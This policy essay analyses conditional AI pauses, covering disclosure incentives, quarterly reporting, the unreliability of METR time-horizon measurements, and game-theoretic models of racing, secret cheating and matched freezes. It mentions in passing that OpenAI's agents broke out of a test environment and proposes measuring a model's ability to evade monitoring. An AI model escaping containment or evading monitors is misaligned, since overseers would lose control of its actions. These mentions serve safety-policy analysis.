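Ronald Dye's *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985) changed one assumption by allowing that the party may have no information and can't prove that it has none. Suppose four of eight developers have not tested, and the other four have results that call for pauses of 0, 2, 4 and 6 months. The developers with 0 and 2 show their results as before. If the other two stay silent, the regulator faces six silent developers and can't tell them apart. It expects an untested model to need the average pause of 3 months, so it orders a pause of (4 × 3 + 4 + 6) / 6, or about 3.7 months, for each of the six. Silence gives the developer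 with a result of 4 a slightly shorter pause, and shortens the pause of the developer with a result of 6 by more than two months.

| Share of developers that have tested | Results that stay hidden | Pause for silent developers | Months saved by hiding a 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 6 | 6.0 months | 0 |
| 90% | 6 | 5.1 months | 0.9 |
| 50% | 4 and 6 | 3.7 months | 2.3 |

Concealment persists because some silent developers really have nothing to report. In the last row, this is true of four of the six. Dye treated ignorance as a matter of luck, but an AI developer can choose to remain ignorant. *Quality Testing and Disclosure* (1985), by Steven Matthews and Andrew Postlewaite, showed that requiring sellers to disclose their test results can lead them not to test.

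A duty to report only threshold crossings makes matters worse. Regulators do nothing to a company that stays silent, so developers below the threshold have no reason to publish their good results, and the sequence that exposes the worst result never begins. To start it, the regulator would have to pause every company that had not proved its model safe, and few governments would do that for silence alone.

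### Reports on fixed dates

A better design makes every covered developer report on fixed dates, whether or not anything has happened. Each quarter, for instance, the developer would list its most capable models, including those used only internally, and the tests it had run on them. For each threshold, it would answer "crossed", "not crossed" or "cannot tell". If no report arrives, the regulator knows at once that the developer has broken the rule. A developer that knows of a crossing and answers "not crossed" has made a false statement, signed by someone at the company. If the rule also specifies the tests, failing to run them is a breach too.

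In the table, this moves developers from the bottom row towards the top. It also makes the act of reporting less revealing, because a rival that learns of a routine quarterly filing can infer nothing from it.

Regulators would also benefit from reports that a developer is still below a threshold. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma" in which governments may lock in bad policies if they act early or leave society exposed if they wait. SB 53 is meant to ease this dilemma by producing evidence about risks. A series of reports from below a threshold would show how quickly a developer was approaching it, which a single alarm cannot.

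The cost of testing is one objection, though a modest one for the largest developers. METR measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes skilled people, so it has to pay people to do the task. Lee (2026) calculates in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that one attempt at a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000 at METR's minimum rate of $50 an hour. A hundred such tasks would cost $800,000, which is little to a frontier company. Lee also doubts that METR could find enough experienced programmers willing to leave their work for weeks, and that shortage is harder to fix with money. The cost would be a much greater burden for a small developer, so the duty should probably cover only companies near the frontier.

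Routine answers are a bigger problem, because a company that has to file every quarter will be tempted to copy its last report. "We cannot rule out a crossing" can be truthful every time and still give the regulator no useful information. The rule could allow that answer once per model and require a stronger test by the next filing date. If that test was also inconclusive, the regulator could treat the model as having crossed the threshold. Developers would then have a reason to pay for tests that can give a clear negative result.

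Crossings can also fall between reporting dates, so a quarterly report can only supplement the duty to report a crossing at once. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese account of figures that Anthropic published in December, highlights three unreleased models from August, September and November. The November model scored well above the company's best public one, and under quarterly reports alone a regulator might not have heard of it until the end of December. Fixed dates still limit how long a developer can hide a crossing just by staying silent, because by the next date it must either report the crossing or lie.

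Some measures are better suited to regular reports than to yes-or-no tests. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how much AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. None of these measures can establish that a model has crossed a weapons threshold, but a sudden change in one would show a regulator what to investigate.

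### How hard a crossing is to measure

Fixed dates help only if the tests can produce a result. The best-known general measure is METR's time horizon, which is how long skilled humans take to do tasks that a model completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found in November that horizons on METR's largely software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months, and that public models had horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks. At that rate, a horizon grows by almost 80 percent between two quarterly reports.

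METR needed the harder tasks because its old ones could no longer measure models' abilities precisely. In February 2026 it estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon between 5 and 66 hours. The range was so wide because too few tasks were beyond the model to show where its ability ended. METR's Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing a single task could have moved the central estimate from about 14.5 hours to 8 or 20. If a pause threshold had been set at 16 hours, the choice of one task could have decided whether the company had to pause. Cotra, who works at METR, wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that it was very hard to distinguish between levels of capability in that range.

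Testing on longer tasks narrows the uncertainty interval but leaves other errors. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to do the tasks. Doubling times changed by less than 10 percent in every variation, but a systematic error as large as the differences between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The trend is therefore much better known than any one model's horizon, which is what a regulator would compare with a threshold. A regulator could still use the trend to predict roughly when a model will cross the threshold and require the most thorough tests around then.

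The time-horizon scale is also uneven. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks of 2 minutes and 30 minutes are almost equally difficult for AI systems, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. A rule that triggered at ten times some earlier horizon would require very different amounts of progress depending on what that earlier horizon was.

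Results also depend on the kind of work. In METR's November tests, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared time horizons inferred from benchmarks with OpenAI's and Google's figures for work inside their own companies. At 80 percent success, the benchmark horizons were 33 and 41 times as long as the companies' figures. A model could therefore be far past a threshold for automating AI research on one measure and well short of it on another, and a developer could choose the second measure in good faith.

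Training compute has become a poor stand-in for capability because better methods get more out of the same computation. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) attributes most of the recent growth in models' abilities to algorithmic progress. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, which was the notification threshold in Biden's executive order. In *backslashN's Shortform*, backslashN (2026) called the disclosure bad news for international agreements that rely on monitoring large computing clusters, since smaller ones might soon be enough. Another user replied that the strongest models could still have used more than 10^26 operations.

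Pretraining loss is a closer measure of capability than compute, but it misses the effects of reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model practices tasks and is rewarded for success. *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese report by 凤凰网科技 on Kaplan's article, gives his figures for two OpenAI models. GPT-4.5 had a lower, and so better, loss than o3, but scored 137 on Anthropic's internal capability index against o3's 149. A limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first. Kaplan also expects such a limit to push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which he thinks carries a greater risk of misaligned behavior. He would add measures of a finished model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research.

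### Setting the trigger early

Errors of this size call for a wide buffer below the danger level. Suppose a model becomes dangerous at a horizon of 40 hours and the measurement may be off by a factor of 2.3. A safe rule must then trigger the pause at a measured 17 hours. If that measurement is accurate and horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, the pause starts more than four months before the danger, which is as long as the leader's whole lead in the opening case. If the measurement is 2.3 times the true value, the pause starts almost nine months early.

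An early trigger also goes off for many models that are not dangerous. Suppose 10 of 100 models have crossed the threshold. A sensitive test flags 9 of those 10 and 27 of the other 90, while a stricter test flags 7 and 5. The sensitive test catches two more crossings but raises 22 more false alarms, or 11 for each extra crossing. If every alarm brings a six-month pause, those 11 add up to 66 months of stopped work. Three-quarters of the developers that the sensitive test flags would pause unnecessarily, and a developer that expects this has a further reason to test weakly.

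Larsen and colleagues would worry less about false alarms, because they think AI progress should slow down now regardless of test results. On that view, an unnecessary pause does little harm. A government that wants a conditional pause because it disagrees needs a less disruptive response to the first alarm. If the sensitive test led only to a report and two weeks of closer testing, the 11 false alarms would lead to 22 weeks of closer testing in total, and the developer would pause only if the closer tests also indicated that the threshold had been crossed. This works only if the closer tests are much better than the first one. They may be for weapons advice, since laboratory trials with novices are more informative than written questions. For automated AI research, METR's experience at Anthropic suggests that even assessors with inside access could finish the two weeks without a clear answer.

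## What formal models say about pausing when progress is hidden

Even perfect tests would inform a developer only about its own models. Its rivals would find out later, and a firm that had agreed to hold back would have to keep doing so without knowing what the others did last month. Game theorists study this problem by specifying what each firm earns and what it can see, then looking for an equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no firm gains by changing only its own. Their models are too simple to predict what a real company will do, but researchers can change one assumption, such as how late rivals find out, and see whether firms in the model still hold back.

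### Two firms and a safety line that moves

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, September 2026) contains the model closest to a conditional pause. In it, two firms risk disaster only while the leader is ahead of safety research. Each firm chooses a speed between 0 (pausing) and 1 (racing) and can change it at any moment. Safety advances at a fixed speed g, which is slower than racing. The level safety has reached resembles a capability threshold that rises as safety improves. A firm that has crossed that threshold can pause until safety catches up and then continue at speed g, which is pacing.

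Until a disaster happens, a firm with capability A_i and a rival with capability A_j earns profit at the rate

exp(αA_i − βA_j).

Each firm's profit rises with its own progress and falls with its rival's. The effect of its own progress (α) is larger than the effect of its rival's (β), so both firms earn more when they advance together. They discount future profits at a rate r.

In one example, Fudenberg and Koh set α = 2, β = 1, r = 3 and g = 1/2. Suppose the risk above the line is a constant rate λ. If both firms pace from the line, their profits grow at 0.5 and they discount them at 3, so the stream is worth 1/(3 − 0.5) = 0.4 for each unit of current profit. If both race, their profits grow at 1 but could end at any moment, so the stream is worth 1/(2 + λ). Pacing is therefore better for both firms if λ is above 0.5. In general, this cutoff is (1 − g)(α − β), the extra growth both firms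 get from racing instead of pacing. Below it, pacing cannot last, because either firm can secure at least the racing payoff by racing, whatever its rival does.

The higher cutoff, (1 − g)α, applies to a leader whose rival will never slow down. If the leader paces on the line for a while, it avoids the risk λ but gives up (1 − g)α of growth from its own progress. When λ is larger than (1 − g)α, the leader gains by slowing down even though its rival keeps going, so racing by both firms is no longer an equilibrium.

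| Risk above the line | In the example | Which equilibria exist |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Below 0.5 | Racing only |
| Between the cutoffs | 0.5 to 1 | Racing and pacing |
| Above (1 − g)α | Above 1 | Pacing only |

A rate of 0.5 means a 39 percent chance of disaster in one unit of time, and a rate of 1 means a 63 percent chance. If the risk grows as the leader moves further above the line, Fudenberg and Koh find the constant rate at which racing would be worth the same and compare it with the cutoffs.

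In the middle region, both firms would rather pace, but if each expects the other to race, both will. Faster safety research can take them out of this region, because racing has less advantage over pacing when safety moves almost as fast as the firms can. If g rises from 0.5 to 0.8, the cutoffs fall to 0.2 and 0.4, so a constant risk of 0.6 is now high enough to rule out both firms racing.

### What the leader gets for waiting

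The comparison of 0.3396 with 0.3448 comes from this middle region. It showed why a leader would not slow down for a rival that races throughout. The leader is on the safety line, at a capability of 0.20, and the laggard is at 0.10. If the leader paces and the laggard races, the laggard catches up after 0.2 units of time. The leader's profit rate stays flat until then, because its own progress adds as much as the laggard's takes away.

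The leader then gains from slowing down only if the laggard also slows once they are level. If the laggard keeps racing, the leader must race too, without its lead, and ends up with the lower of the two figures. If the laggard slows to the pace of safety, the leader gets 0.3699, about 7 percent more than from racing, even though it never recovers its lead. (Fudenberg and Koh do not report this last figure, but it follows from their formulas.)

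A leader that sees a laggard racing to catch up can't tell whether the laggard intends to stop once they are level or to overtake. In the pacing equilibrium, the laggard races until it has caught up, because going slower would make the leader less willing to wait. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* also finds conditions in which the frontrunner prefers to pause while the laggard still gains by racing to close the gap.

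There is also a limit to how long the firms will wait. Models already above the line stay dangerous during a pause, so the firms give up growth at once, but the danger ends only when safety catches up. With constant risk and the numbers above, two evenly matched firms would rather race than pause for longer than about 0.12 units of time if the risk is 0.9, or about 0.04 if it is 0.6. Firms too far above the line will race even though they would have paced if they had started on it. This is another reason to set a trigger early, before the required pause becomes too long for firms to want to keep it.

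### How late a rival can find out

Fudenberg and Koh first assume that each firm sees the other's capability immediately, then add an observation lag, L. A firm's progress becomes public, and can earn profits or create risk, only after L units of time. Each firm knows its own current capability but sees its rival's as it was L earlier. The firms start with equal capability after a period of pacing together, and their public models are exactly on the safety line. Each keeps pacing as long as everything it sees is consistent with pacing, and otherwise races forever.

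A firm that breaks this arrangement gains in the following way.

1. At time 0 it starts to race, and its rival sees nothing.
2. At time L its faster progress begins to show. The rival sees it and starts racing too.
3. The rival's extra progress takes another L to reach the public, so the cheating firm's public lead keeps growing until 2L, when it reaches (1 − g)L.
4. Both firms now race at the same speed. The cheating firm keeps its lead, and the higher profits that come with it, until a disaster ends them.

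B(L) is the payoff from cheating when the lag is L, and P(0) is the payoff from pacing. B(L) rises with L because a longer lag allows a larger lead. In the middle region, pacing can hold only if L is no longer than L*, the lag at which B(L*) = P(0).

With constant risk and the same numbers as before, the formula becomes

B(L) = 1/(1.5 + λ) − e^(−(1.5 + λ)L) × [1/(1.5 + λ) − 1/(2 + λ)].

The payoff from cheating is 1/(2 + λ), the same as mutual racing, if the rival finds out at once. It is 1/(1.5 + λ) if the rival never finds out, because the rival keeps pacing while the cheating firm races. A longer lag in detection raises the payoff from the first value towards the second. At a risk of λ = 0.9, the payoff is 0.345 with no lag and 0.382 with a lag of 0.3, and it reaches 0.4, the payoff from pacing, at a lag of about 0.61. At a risk of 0.6, the payoff with no lag is already 0.385, so a lag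 of about 0.09 is enough to make cheating worthwhile.

| Risk λ | Cheating pays, if seen at once | Cheating pays, if never seen | Longest lag at which pacing holds (L*) | Extra profit rate from racing for that long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.400 | 0.500 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.385 | 0.476 | 0.09 | 9% |
| 0.7 | 0.370 | 0.455 | 0.20 | 22% |
| 0.8 | 0.357 | 0.435 | 0.35 | 42% |
| 0.9 | 0.345 | 0.417 | 0.61 | 84% |
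| 1.0 | 0.333 | 0.400 | Any | No limit |

These lags come from putting illustrative numbers into the paper's formula and do not appear in the paper itself. They are in the model's units of time, so they do not forecast how many months of secrecy an AI agreement could survive. With r = 3, a profit one unit of time away is worth 5 percent of the same profit today, so if the unit were a year, the firms would be extremely impatient.

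The last column does not depend on the units. It compares the profit rate from a firm's models after it races in secret for L* with the rate if it had paced, assuming no disaster occurs. At a risk of 0.9, the arrangement holds even with a lag long enough for a cheating firm to raise its profit rate by 84 percent. At a risk of 0.6, it fails once the lag allows a gain of more than 9 percent.

The more dangerous the technology, the more secrecy the arrangement can tolerate, because a firm that races in secret also brings disaster closer for itself. Pacing can hold with any lag if the danger is at or above the higher cutoff, but it cannot hold below the lower cutoff, however short the lag. Secrecy therefore matters most between the two cutoffs, where the danger is great enough to make both firms want to pace but not great enough to deter a firm that could get ahead unseen.

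A short lag makes pacing possible but doesn't guarantee it, because both firms racing is an equilibrium at every lag. A firm that expects its rival to race can't reduce the risk by staying behind. Faster progress would also make any given lag more harmful, since a firm could build a larger lead in the same number of weeks.

### What the lag leaves out

Firms in this model send no notifications and learn about each other only from what becomes public. Fudenberg and Koh infer that firms could benefit from committing to reveal their internal progress earlier, for instance through embedded evaluators. A prompt and honest report would cut the lag L to almost nothing. But a firm that wants to race in secret would be writing its own report, and if it gains from cheating and faces no penalty for lying, it also gains from filing a false report. A duty to notify therefore shortens the lag only if someone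 can check the reports or punish false ones, which is the q·F side of the reporting condition.

The formal model also treats the lag as fixed, whereas a real developer decides how long to keep an AI model internal, and one racing in secret would probably keep its models hidden for longer than usual. A longer lag would also delay a firm's income in the formal model, but the firms can't choose the lag.

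The formula also assumes that hidden models carry no risk and earn nothing until they are deployed, which isn't true of AI developers. Internal models already write much of the code for their successors, so a developer gains from them before release. That makes secret racing more tempting and shortens the lag an agreement can survive. But OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment, so an internal model can also cause a disaster before release, which makes secret racing less attractive. If internal models greatly speed up a developer's research and the developer trusts its containment, the temptation is probably stronger than the fear, and the true L* is shorter than the formula gives.

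The two firms in Fudenberg and Koh's lag model also start level. Their analysis of a leader and a laggard covers only visible progress, so they have not solved the case of a leader with a four-month head start and hidden progress.

### When rivals cannot see the pause

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, someone asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. "I think so," he said. A firm willing to pause on that condition needs to learn that its rivals have stopped, as well as whether they are cheating. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models the news that rivals have stopped.

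In this model, published two months before *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, both firms advance at the same fixed speed until they stop, and a firm that stops can never resume. The risk comes from pushing the frontier forward, so it ends once both have stopped. If each firm immediately sees when the other stops, the race cannot go beyond a certain level of capability. At that level, a firm would prefer to stop even if it were sure its rival would never advance again, so a firm that stops there knows its rival will see it stop and do the same.

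Delay weakens that assurance. When one firm stops first, its rival keeps advancing, taking its profits and prolonging the danger until news of the stop arrives. In Fudenberg and Koh's numerical example, the payoff is 10 per unit of current profit if both firms stop at once and 1.18 if both race forever. Even so, racing forever is an equilibrium if the news takes more than 15 units of time to arrive on average. With faster news, every equilibrium in the example ends with both firms stopping, but each would still rather stop second. When news arrives fast enough, the expected overshoot is at most roughly proportional to the average delay.

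Faster news can also do harm. Suppose some firms would never stop, and each firm puts the odds that its rival is willing to stop at 0.09, or a probability of about 8 percent. In the same example, with an average delay of 3 units, in one equilibrium both willing firms stop immediately. If the delay falls to 1 unit, every equilibrium is a race that lasts until disaster. Each firm now loses so little by waiting to see whether its rival has stopped that it waits too, and neither stops. At a delay of half a unit, the news arrives fast enough for a firm to gain by stopping first.

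This effect probably reflects extreme distrust more than transparency in general. In the example, it appears only when a firm thinks there is about a 7 to 12 percent chance that its rival is willing to stop. But recovery is also slow when trust is that low. With a delay of half a unit and odds of 0.09, the paper's upper bound on the chance that two willing firms race forever is still about 90 percent, compared with less than 1 percent at even odds.

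Unlike a stop in this model, a conditional pause is meant to end. Fudenberg and Koh note that if firms can resume, the argument that a visible race must stop at a certain level fails. Threats to resume could sustain a race beyond that level, but they could also support a stop well before it. Being able to restart makes a pause easier both to enter and to abandon, and Fudenberg and Koh leave the balance between those effects to later work.

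### When knowing more makes a race worse

Older models give a more direct reason to be wary of disclosure. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman 2013; journal version 2016) describes teams that differ in capability and choose once how much safety to give up for speed. Each team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's project then causes a disaster with probability one minus its safety level.

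Suppose there are two teams, each draws its capability at random between 0 and 2, and each thinks a rival's success would be as bad as a disaster. The formulas give the following chances of disaster:

- 0 percent if neither team knows anyone's capability, including its own
- 33 percent if each team knows only its own
- 42 percent if both teams know both

A team that knows its rival is close behind has a strong reason to cut safety, because a small sacrifice could decide who wins. If the gap is 0.2, the winner ends up with a safety level of 0.2 and an 80 percent chance of disaster. With full information, the stronger team also knows when its lead is wide enough to be careful without losing, but in this example the added danger in close races outweighs that benefit.

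Public knowledge of capabilities becomes safer than private knowledge when rivals are less hostile and capability matters less. If each team thinks a rival's success is half as bad as a disaster and capabilities lie between 0 and 0.5, the chance of disaster is 67 percent when all capabilities are public and 78 percent when each team knows only its own. The risk is still lowest, at 50 percent, when no team knows even its own capability, but developers that test their own models could hardly return to that state.

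In these calculations, the team with the highest score always wins, however small its lead. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) relaxes that assumption by adding luck. A number m sets how decisive a lead is. A lead of 0.2 gives a state a 55 percent chance of winning if m is 1, and a 98 percent chance if m is 20. Revealing capabilities still makes close rivals more reckless and distant ones more relaxed. But with luck added, public information is less dangerous than private information unless small leads are highly decisive.

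The race for the atomic bomb shows how much harm a false belief about a rival can do. The US government did not know how far Germany had progressed, and Einstein later said that he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known the Germans would fail. Better information might have slowed that race, because the rival was far behind. If an AI leader's nearest competitor trails by only a few months, full disclosure might instead show the leader that its rival is close.

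The effect of a leader's pause on the laggard is just as uncertain. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, models when states would deploy a technology before learning how to make it safe. If the rivals are only moderately hostile, or the laggard is not very capable, the laggard uses the risky technology only if it catches up. A pause that lets it catch up could then lead it to deploy a second dangerous system. According to Emery-Xu and colleagues, an earlier version of this work found that a wider gap between rivals raises the risk if they are bitter enemies and lowers it if they are less hostile. Whether letting a rival catch up makes the world safer could therefore depend on how hostile the two are.

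### When shared ruin deters nobody

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, greater danger encourages restraint. Tan (2026) reaches the opposite conclusion in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*. In Tan's model, two players compete to deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system able to do all the cognitive work that people can. The first to deploy pays a cost I. The system is safe with probability π, in which case the first to deploy takes nearly the whole prize V. If it isn't safe, both players suffer a loss D.

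A player that deploys first expects πV − (1 − π)D − I, while one that lets its rival go first expects −(1 − π)D. The expected loss from disaster is the same in both cases, so the player prefers to go first whenever πV is larger than I. If π = 0.8 and I = 10, it prefers to go first when the prize exceeds 12.5, whatever the size of D. But if D = 500, deploying has a positive expected value only when the prize exceeds 137.5. For prizes between 12.5 and 137.5, a rational player deploys first even though it expects a loss. Tan calls this range the suicide region. If D doubles to 1,000, the range extends to 262.5.

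A player that thinks its own system is more likely to be safe than its rival's has an even stronger reason to deploy first. If it puts those chances at 80 and 60 percent, as in RogerDearnaley's example, and D = 500, it would rather deploy first even if the prize were worth nothing. Tan proposes sharing the prize or imposing liability on whoever deploys an unsafe system. In the example with D = 500, the loser would have to receive about 48 percent of the prize for the players to wait as long as is best for them jointly.

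The disaster cancels out of the comparison only because Tan assumes that if one player holds back, the other immediately deploys with the same chance of catastrophe. This leaves out the possibility that both wait while safety research continues. If the leader's nearest rival is four months behind, the assumption is false for most of that time, because nobody else can deploy an equally capable system yet. The leader's restraint therefore does reduce the danger during that period. The model fits the end of a close race much better than the start of a pause by a clear leader.

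Tan makes a similar distinction about verification. If monitoring shows that a rival is far from being able to deploy, the leader can stop worrying about it and spend time on safety. Near the end of the race, a laggard could learn from the same monitoring that it is about to lose everything, and it might rush out an unsafe system of its own. Tan argues for this "breakout" in words rather than deriving it from the equations. A breakout is plausible if the laggard already has something worth deploying, but less so if it is still months from a usable system.

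### Which assumptions decide the answer

The models disagree about disclosure partly because they give the players different ways to respond to it. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, each team chooses its level of safety only once. A team that learns a rival is equally capable can only cut corners on safety, because it has no later move with which to reward the rival's restraint or punish its recklessness. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, two equally advanced firms can watch each other and pace themselves, because each knows that if it races, the other will too. Learning that a rival is close behind can therefore support an agreement in this model.

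The models also differ in what a pause does to the danger. In *Racing to Ruin*, the danger ends when both firms stop. Fudenberg and Koh briefly consider what happens if finished systems remain dangerous for good. In that case, the rate at which the risk grows restrains the firms, and a uniformly higher level of risk makes the race longer, because firms that already expect disaster have less to protect. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* avoids this problem by letting safety research catch up with existing systems. If safety research did not progress during a pause, much of the case for waiting would disappear.

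Under a conditional pause, a leader reports both that it has crossed the threshold and that it has stopped, and these models treat the two separately. News of the crossing shows rivals how far the leader has got, which could make a close laggard more reckless if small leads decide the race. A willing rival needs to know that the leader has stopped before it stops too. Rivals that hear only about the crossing may speed up, and if they learn late that the leader has stopped, they may have no reason to slow down until it is too late to matter.

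If the leader reported confidentially to a regulator, the regulator could order a stop without showing rivals the test results. Rivals would still learn something from the order, but less than from the results themselves. In the lag model, fear of a rival's response keeps each firm honest. With confidential reports, the regulator's penalties would have to keep firms honest instead. No such regulator exists between states, so the leader would have to notify the rival most likely to exploit the news.

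## Matched pauses and what each side gains from them

A leader would have less to fear from notifying its rivals if its report also made them pause. The size of that benefit depends on who has to pause and when. Suppose the leader crosses the threshold with a six-month lead, every pause lasts six months, and both sides advance at the same speed when they aren't paused.

If only the reporting leader pauses, the laggard keeps working and catches up just as the leader restarts. With a nine-month pause, the laggard would be three months ahead by then.

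In a freeze, one party's report stops everyone where they are. The leader restarts with its six-month lead intact, however long the pause lasts.

A ceiling lets laggards catch up with the leader but not pass it. The laggard in the example needs all six months to catch up, so the leader loses its whole lead, just as it would if it stopped alone. The ceiling helps the leader only when the pause outlasts the lead, because the laggard then has to wait instead of pulling ahead. The best-known pause proposal took this form. As *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* recounts, the Future of Life Institute called in a March 2023 open letter for six months without training any system more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. OpenAI would have had to stop at once, while its rivals could have kept working until they matched it. More than 30,000 people signed, but no company paused.

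Parties could also pause separately, each when it reaches the threshold. If the leader is six months ahead and each pause lasts six months, the leader loses its lead during its own pause. But the laggard reaches the threshold just as the leader restarts and must then pause too, so by the end of the year the leader is six months ahead again.

| Rule | Lead after a six-month pause | Lead after a nine-month pause | Who has most reason to refuse |
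|---|---|---|---|
| Only the reporter stops | None | Three months behind | The leader |
| Freeze | 6 months | 6 months | A laggard that is catching up |
| Ceiling at the leader's level | None | None | The leader |
| Separate pauses | None at first, 6 months once the laggard has paused too | None at first, 6 months once the laggard has paused too | Anyone who expects the others to cheat |

The starting case values a month of lead at 10 units and stopping at 15, and a leader caught concealing a crossing loses 100. With these values, a leader that has to stop alone or under a ceiling reports only if the chance of discovery is at least 45 percent. In a freeze, the leader loses no lead and still gains 15, so it would report a crossing even if there were no chance of discovery.

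With separate pauses, the leader has to guess what the laggard will do. Let p be the chance that the laggard reports its own crossing and stops. The leader then expects a lasting loss of 60 × (1 − p), against a gain of 15, so it reports even if it has no fear of discovery, provided p is at least 0.75. That is a lot of trust to place in a competitor that is also tempted to conceal, since hiding its own crossing could let the laggard stay level instead of falling six months behind.

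Separate pauses can also discourage the sharing of safety work. If a pause ends as soon as protections are in place, a laggard that can copy the leader's published protections may need to stop for only two months. The leader would then recover two months of lead instead of six, so it would benefit from keeping its methods private.

### A leader that wants everyone to stop

A freeze removes the reason to hide a crossing, but it also lets a developer halt its competitors by reporting one. Suppose a laggard is gaining half a month on the leader every month. A six-month freeze would save the leader three months of lead, worth 30 units, whether or not its system is dangerous. The leader might therefore announce a crossing on weak evidence. Vague thresholds would help it do this too, since a developer that can argue that a model is probably below the threshold can usually argue that it might be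 above it.

The leader could also report truthfully, stop its rivals and secretly carry on. After six months it would be a year ahead instead of six months, a gain of 60. It would forgo the 15 it gains by stopping and risk losing 100 if caught. So it cheats unless the chance of discovery is at least 45 percent, the same threshold as when it had to stop alone. Under the freeze, the leader no longer has a reason to lie about the crossing, but it has an equally strong reason to lie about whether it has paused.

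This may still be an improvement. Everyone now knows the danger exists, and outsiders know which company to watch. Stopping is also worth more to the leader once its rivals have stopped. If the benefit rose from 15 to 30, a 30 percent chance of discovery would be enough to deter it from cheating.

Laggards will foresee both tricks and may dispute the alarm. In his first essay on pacing, in September 2026, Amodei warned about the speed of AI progress and asked Washington to sell China no powerful chips or chipmaking equipment and to crack down on smuggling and on remote access to data centers outside China. China's commerce ministry attacked the essay within days, as Stan (2026) reported in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*. Amodei could be sincere about the danger and still appear to Beijing to be asking for help holding China back.

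One remedy is to make a freeze slightly disadvantageous to the reporter. Suppose laggards may keep working for the first two of the six months, which leaves the leader four months ahead. If the leader reports a real crossing, it then loses 20 and gains 15, so a 5 percent chance of discovery is enough to make it report. If it raises a false alarm, it loses 20 and gains nothing, unless a laggard was already closing in. The laggards would still be four months short of the threshold when they stopped, so the extra work would add little danger. Having an outsider quickly confirm the crossing would be a better safeguard, where possible.

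### Why a laggard would accept its place

A freeze suits a laggard that is losing ground. If the leader's AI speeds up the leader's own research, so that its lead grows by half a month every month, six more months of racing would take that lead from six months to nine. A freeze would hold it at six, so the leader would give up three months of extra lead. Each side's attitude to a freeze therefore depends on which side it thinks is moving faster, and the two may disagree. Both will refuse if each believes it is gaining on the other, but both might sign if each fears it is losing ground.

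A laggard that expects to catch up needs something in return for pausing. A fixed end date is the easiest concession, because the freeze then only delays the laggard's chance to catch up. The leader could also share its safety methods, or let the laggard use its existing model for medicine and ordinary business. A share of the eventual profits would be more persuasive, but in Tan's example it would cost the leader almost half the prize.

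Access to chips is an obvious thing for the United States to offer China in a deal. But Amodei wants the United States to seek coordination with China while keeping its export controls, because he relies on those controls to make slower progress feasible for democracies. That plan is coherent for a leader that doubts a deal is possible, but it withholds one of the things most likely to bring a deal about.

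In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised that if a careful project that shares its values comes close to building AGI first, it will stop competing with that project and help it. A typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years." In effect, OpenAI agreed in advance to stop if it fell behind, in return for a part in the winning project. But the charter does not define which projects would qualify or when one would count as close, as Felstead (2025) points out in *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, so OpenAI can decide both after it has fallen behind.

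### Coordinated pausing between companies

Alaga and Schuett (2023), in *Coordinated Pausing*, worked out a fuller scheme for companies. It has five steps:

1. Developers or outside testers check frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. If a model fails, meaning that it shows such a capability, its developer stops training and fine-tuning it. The developer also stops developing and deploying similar models, and publishes no related research.
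3. Other developers receive notice of the failure and pause their own work on similar models in the same way.
4. Researchers analyze the capability, and developers put adequate precautions in place.
5. Developers resume only once they have met certain safety thresholds.

The ban on publishing limits what laggards learn from a notification. Much else depends on what counts as "similar". If models six months behind the leader's count, the scheme works as a freeze. Otherwise, laggards can keep working until their models resemble the leader's, and the scheme is close to a ceiling. In the starting case, a leader would report under the freeze but might stay silent under the near-ceiling.

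The scheme comes in four versions. In the first, pausing is voluntary and only public pressure makes anyone do it, so the leader cannot count on its rivals to pause. In the second, developers sign a contract with one another to commission outside testing, notify the other signatories of a failure, and pause. In the third, each developer signs a separate contract with the same auditor, which tests all the developers' frontier models and tells every developer to stop when any model fails. In the fourth, the law requires testing and pausing.

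Once an outside auditor runs the tests, the leader can no longer suppress a bad result, though it can still hide the model. All developers have to use the same auditor, because those free to choose would tend to pick a lenient one. An auditor that orders its own clients to stop might also face lawsuits over their lost profits.

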